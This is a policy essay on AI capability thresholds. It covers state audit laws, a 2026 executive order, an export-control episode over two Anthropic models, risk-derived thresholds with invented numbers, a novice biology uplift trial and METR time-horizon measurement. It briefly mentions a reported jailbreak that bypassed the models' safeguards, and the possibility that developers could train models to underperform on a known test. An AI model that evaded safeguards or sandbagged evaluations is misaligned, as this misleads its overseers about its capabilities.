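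Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

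The auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Because the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, the audit should reveal whether a company skipped its tests or ignored their results. An auditor would easily find lapses like Anthropic's early ones, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. At present, the public mostly learns of such lapses when a company chooses to disclose them.

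The law does not require the auditor to assess whether the thresholds are adequate. A company with lax thresholds could pass every year, just as a reactor crew can score well in drills with an action level that is set too high. Auditors will also have trouble with thresholds that depend on judgement. They can confirm that the right people met, saw the evidence and recorded their reasons, but not that another group would have reached the same conclusion.

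### The June 2026 order and its classified threshold

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines the models it covers by capability instead of computation. It directed national security agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks or defend against them. A model that meets the classified standard is a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

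Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The deadline for defining a covered model was 1 August (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Officials finished the framework that month but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

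Some secrecy is justified, because attackers could learn from a published test of hacking ability what the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead to the director of the National Security Agency both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances and do not depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. This would deal with errors while keeping the test secret.

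### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

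The cause was reportedly a jailbreak. Another American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which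 changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

No published capability threshold governed any of this. The definition of a covered frontier model was not due until August, and the order disclaimed any power to require permission. The letter relied on two older export powers, neither of which mentions a level of AI capability. One covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers goods that foreign military intelligence services might obtain. The government had one published compute threshold, in a January 2025 rule on exporting the weights of closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. The administration had already said it would not enforce that rule, and the letter did not rely on it.

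The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department's head of export controls told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

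There is a case for acting this way. If the jailbreak did give users access to a powerful hacking tool, officials had days at most to respond, and no threshold written in advance would have covered every such flaw. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. Nuclear regulators also allow for surprises. For example, an armed attack on a plant triggers an emergency even if every gauge reads normal.

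But reactor operators know about that trigger beforehand, and it applies to all of them. Anthropic's claim that other models had the same weakness would have mattered under a public rule, because the rule would have covered those models too. Without one, nobody outside the government could tell whether Anthropic's models were unusually dangerous or officials had singled the company out. Suspicion was natural, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation of that kind.

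After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6, though it could have refused. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to release it widely.

Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a temporary export control once it identifies the technical features that concern it, so that every developer knows what level worries the government. Just Security asks for public guidance on the threat behind the letter, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models are to have the same vulnerabilities.

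## A proposal to derive capability thresholds from tolerable risk

The state laws and OpenAI's framework define the scale of catastrophe they cover but set no limit on its probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting with such a limit. A regulator or developer would first decide what likelihood and severity of harm to tolerate, then work out how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards.

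### The case for starting with risk

A company that releases a powerful model accepts some risk, whether or not it has worked out how much. It might be accepting a 0.01% higher chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. Other people bear most of that risk, so Koessler and colleagues think a regulator should ideally decide how much is acceptable. If no regulator does, they think the company should write down its own limit.

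A capability threshold alone doesn't provide such a limit, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Developers in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way may be too strict if hardly anyone would attempt the attack. Thresholds for different dangers may also unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk. A company that expresses the risks from hacking and biology in the same unit, such as expected deaths a year, can see which deserves more of its safety budget.

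Fixing the limit early also matters because a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are not reliable enough for a company to simply compare each new model with the limit. There have been few incidents to learn from, rare and extreme events are hard to estimate in any field, and nobody fully understands why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Capability tests are much less uncertain, so Koessler and colleagues propose using the risk limit to help set the capability threshold, and relying mainly on that threshold when deciding about a particular model.

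A risk model connects the risk limit to the capability threshold by mapping the steps from a capability to a harm. The developer sets the threshold at the level of capability where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. But Koessler and colleagues want the limit to inform the decision, not determine it. A company could keep a threshold that seems too loose if it had good reason to distrust the estimates, or if the capability brought large benefits. That is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it gives companies back some of the discretion the limit was supposed to remove.

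### Numerical targets in other industries

Regulators elsewhere have set limits of this kind for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected several.

| Industry | What the target covers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | At most 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public, per plant-year | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
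| US rocket launches | Debris, toxic release and blast combined | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion a year |

The aviation target amounts to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The Dutch rule is deliberately stricter about large accidents, so an accident that kills a hundred times as many people must be ten thousand times less likely.

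Most industries compare an estimated risk directly with the target. American nuclear regulation is closer to the AI proposal, because the NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether plants in general need a new requirement. ICRP also derived the dose limit for workers from a tolerable risk, about 5% over a working life.

These precedents are less helpful for choosing a number. Some regulators have looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, and the NRC compared nuclear power with coal. Most seem to have copied another industry or country, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, their limits range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

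Koessler and colleagues suspect that copying risk thresholds from other industries won't work because AI's benefits are too different. Maritime regulators use company revenue to estimate an industry's benefit to society, but a scientific discovery made with AI could be worth far more than the developer earns from it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Every input in this example is invented. Suppose that 10 people a year seriously try to release a dangerous pathogen, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Then

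10 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year.

This is an average over a very long time, since there would be one attack every thousand years. Now suppose a model triples each person's chance of success:

10 × 0.0003 × 10,000 = 30 expected deaths a year.

The model adds 20. If the regulator tolerates an increase of at most 10, the model needs safeguards. To find the capability threshold, the regulator works backwards:

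largest multiple allowed = 1 + (tolerated increase ÷ expected deaths without the model) = 1 + (10 ÷ 10) = 2.

The threshold is therefore the ability to double an attacker's chance of success. That is clearer than "significantly help", and researchers could try to test it. But the threshold depends heavily on how many people would attempt such an attack, which nobody knows.

| People attempting an attack each year | Expected deaths without the model | Highest chance of success allowed with it | Multiple of the original chance |
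|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11% | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.02% | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.011% | 1.1 |

A tenfold error in the original chance of success or in the deaths per attack would change the multiple by the same amount, because the formula uses only the product of the three inputs. If two inputs were each ten times too low, the correct multiple would be 1.01.

The tolerated increase is also open to dispute. Ten extra deaths a year means one additional attack every thousand years, which is extremely lax by industrial standards. The loosest industrial limit for an accident killing 1,000 people is one in a million a year. If the regulator applied that limit to this attack, which is ten times as deadly, it would allow only 0.01 extra expected deaths a year, and the multiple would be 1.001. A regulator that used an industrial target would in effect require safeguards for any model that gave attackers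 any help.

A model may also lead more people to attempt an attack. If it doubled both the number of attackers and their chance of success, expected deaths would rise from 10 to 40, but a test of individual success would show only the permitted doubling.

Finally, "without the model" needs a definition. It could mean a world with no AI or one with the models already on sale. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include in this baseline the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

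### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure one of these inputs, the change in a person's chance of success, with an uplift trial. They give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory.

The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work out for themselves how to do tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks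 were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The team pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

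In the invented example, a multiple of 1.4 would be well below the threshold if one person a year attempted an attack, and above it if 100 did. With 10 attackers the threshold is 2, which is within the trial's range, so the trial would not show whether the multiple is above or below the threshold.

The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

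people per group ≈ 16 × average rate × (1 − average rate) ÷ difference².

To detect a doubling from 5% to 10%, that is

16 × 0.075 × 0.925 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 440.

The sample size needed to detect a rise from 5% to 5.5%, the multiple of 1.1 in the example, is about 32,000. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, since the top of its range is a multiple of 2.6.

Claude Opus 4, one of the models in this trial, had given people a much larger advantage in Anthropic's test of written weapons plans. The two trials measured different things, but the contrast fits Hong and colleagues' finding that strong results on written tasks can overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

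The way participants used the models may partly explain the results. Two-fifths of those with access to AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to interpret, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Later novices will probably have more practice using AI.

All this limits what we can learn from the trial about the models of December 2026. Most participants' models dated from the first half of 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. By the time the team published its results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. It can't show that a current model is safe and is no evidence that one is dangerous.

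The figures for people without AI should remain useful for longer because they show how hard the work is, but they still need careful interpretation. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. However, unlike a determined attacker, they could not study at home or continue after eight weeks.

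### Measuring a dose and measuring a capability

ICRP could convert a tolerable risk into a dose because it had decades of cancer data, although the linear no-threshold model is an assumption at low doses. If the true risk per sievert were twice ICRP's figure, the 20 mSv limit would only have to fall to 10 mSv to keep the risk the same. In the invented example, a tenfold error moves the threshold from 2 to either 1.1 or 11, depending on its direction.

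AI developers lack both a record of outcomes and a good scale for capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measuring how much better one model is than another requires a unit that always represents the same improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. Benchmarks rank models reasonably well, but a small increase in score may correspond to a huge improvement in ability or almost none.

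METR's time horizon is a well-known attempt at a meaningful unit. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the unit on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

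The readings are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a dosimeter were that imprecise, a reading of 20 mSv could mean a dose anywhere from about 9 to 110 mSv, and an employer could not tell whether a worker was well within the limit or far over it. Opus 4.6 could already do most of METR's tasks, so few hard ones were left to measure it by. As the tasks run out, the results depend more on how analysts process the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less.

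METR responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving but getting harder to measure. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Work that depends on judgment was harder to score, and the models were weaker at it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

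Harder tests are expensive, because skilled people have to do the tasks too. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* works out the cost of having two people attempt each of 50 new tasks that take 32 hours:

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours,

which could easily cost more than a million dollars before anyone has paid to write the tasks. More access does not necessarily solve the problem either. When METR studied AI research inside Anthropic, METR found that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations.

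The trend is easier to measure than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that factor corresponds to about

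log₂(2.3) × 3.6 ≈ 4.3 months.

If this were the only source of error, a developer with a threshold at a particular horizon could therefore predict the date of crossing to within four or five months either way. That is useful for scheduling work on safeguards, but much less useful for deciding whether a model ready for release today has crossed the threshold.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to build the risk models that the 2024 proposal needs. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They first estimate these factors without AI, mainly from historical cases. Then they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had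 an AI model that could solve a given test problem but nothing harder.

They also break an attack into steps, because modest help at each step can add up. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a model raises each to 70%. The chance of completing the attack rises from

0.5⁴ ≈ 6% to 0.7⁴ ≈ 24%.

Experts give a best guess and a range for each estimate. A computer then repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a range for the total damage. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

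*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of them. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine human experts each had to make 50 estimates. That was too laborious to repeat, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other scenarios.

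In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, and some of their estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than tenfold. In the invented biology example, an error of that size in the number of attackers made the threshold almost meaningless. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

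Similar work on biology has less data to draw on. So few biological attacks have occurred that history provides only an upper limit on how common they are. Murray and colleagues cite estimates by Luca Righetti and John Halstead of how the risk of a deliberate epidemic would change if AI enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

### The objection about false precision

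A critic could reasonably say that numbers like these are worse than an openly vague threshold, because readers may assume that someone measured a figure like "10.4 expected deaths a year", whereas they can tell that "significantly" is a judgement. The estimates may also carry the experts' biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an expert who puts too much weight on a recent, well-publicised failure. Koessler and colleagues add that a company could pick inputs that produce the answer it wants and give the result "an added veneer of plausibility".

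Murray and colleagues reply that a number can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and the next year's losses hardly change, someone has to explain the error. A prediction of "significant" harm is consistent with almost any outcome. Published numbers also let experts see exactly where they disagree.

To make manipulation harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily steer the total, and having regulators check the results. Developers could also avoid false precision by using broad probability bands, as Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025.

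The objection is a good reason not to use a single estimate as a trigger. In the invented example, a company that can assume anywhere from 1 to 100 attackers could justify any threshold from 11 down to 1.1. But a company that relies on the word "significantly" also makes such assumptions, without stating them. If it decides that doubling a novice's chance of success is not significant, it has assumed that few people will try, that few will die, or that the extra deaths are tolerable. Publishing the whole range of estimates would let outsiders challenge that assumption.

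The reply that numbers are testable works better for cybercrime, where losses accumulate every year, than for a biological attack expected once in a thousand years. There will never be enough such attacks to check the estimate. A developer could still publish the threshold that each plausible set of inputs implies and adopt one from the cautious end. If that threshold were a multiple of 1.1, the developer would have to add safeguards without waiting for a trial to detect the effect, because such a trial would need more than 60,000 novices.
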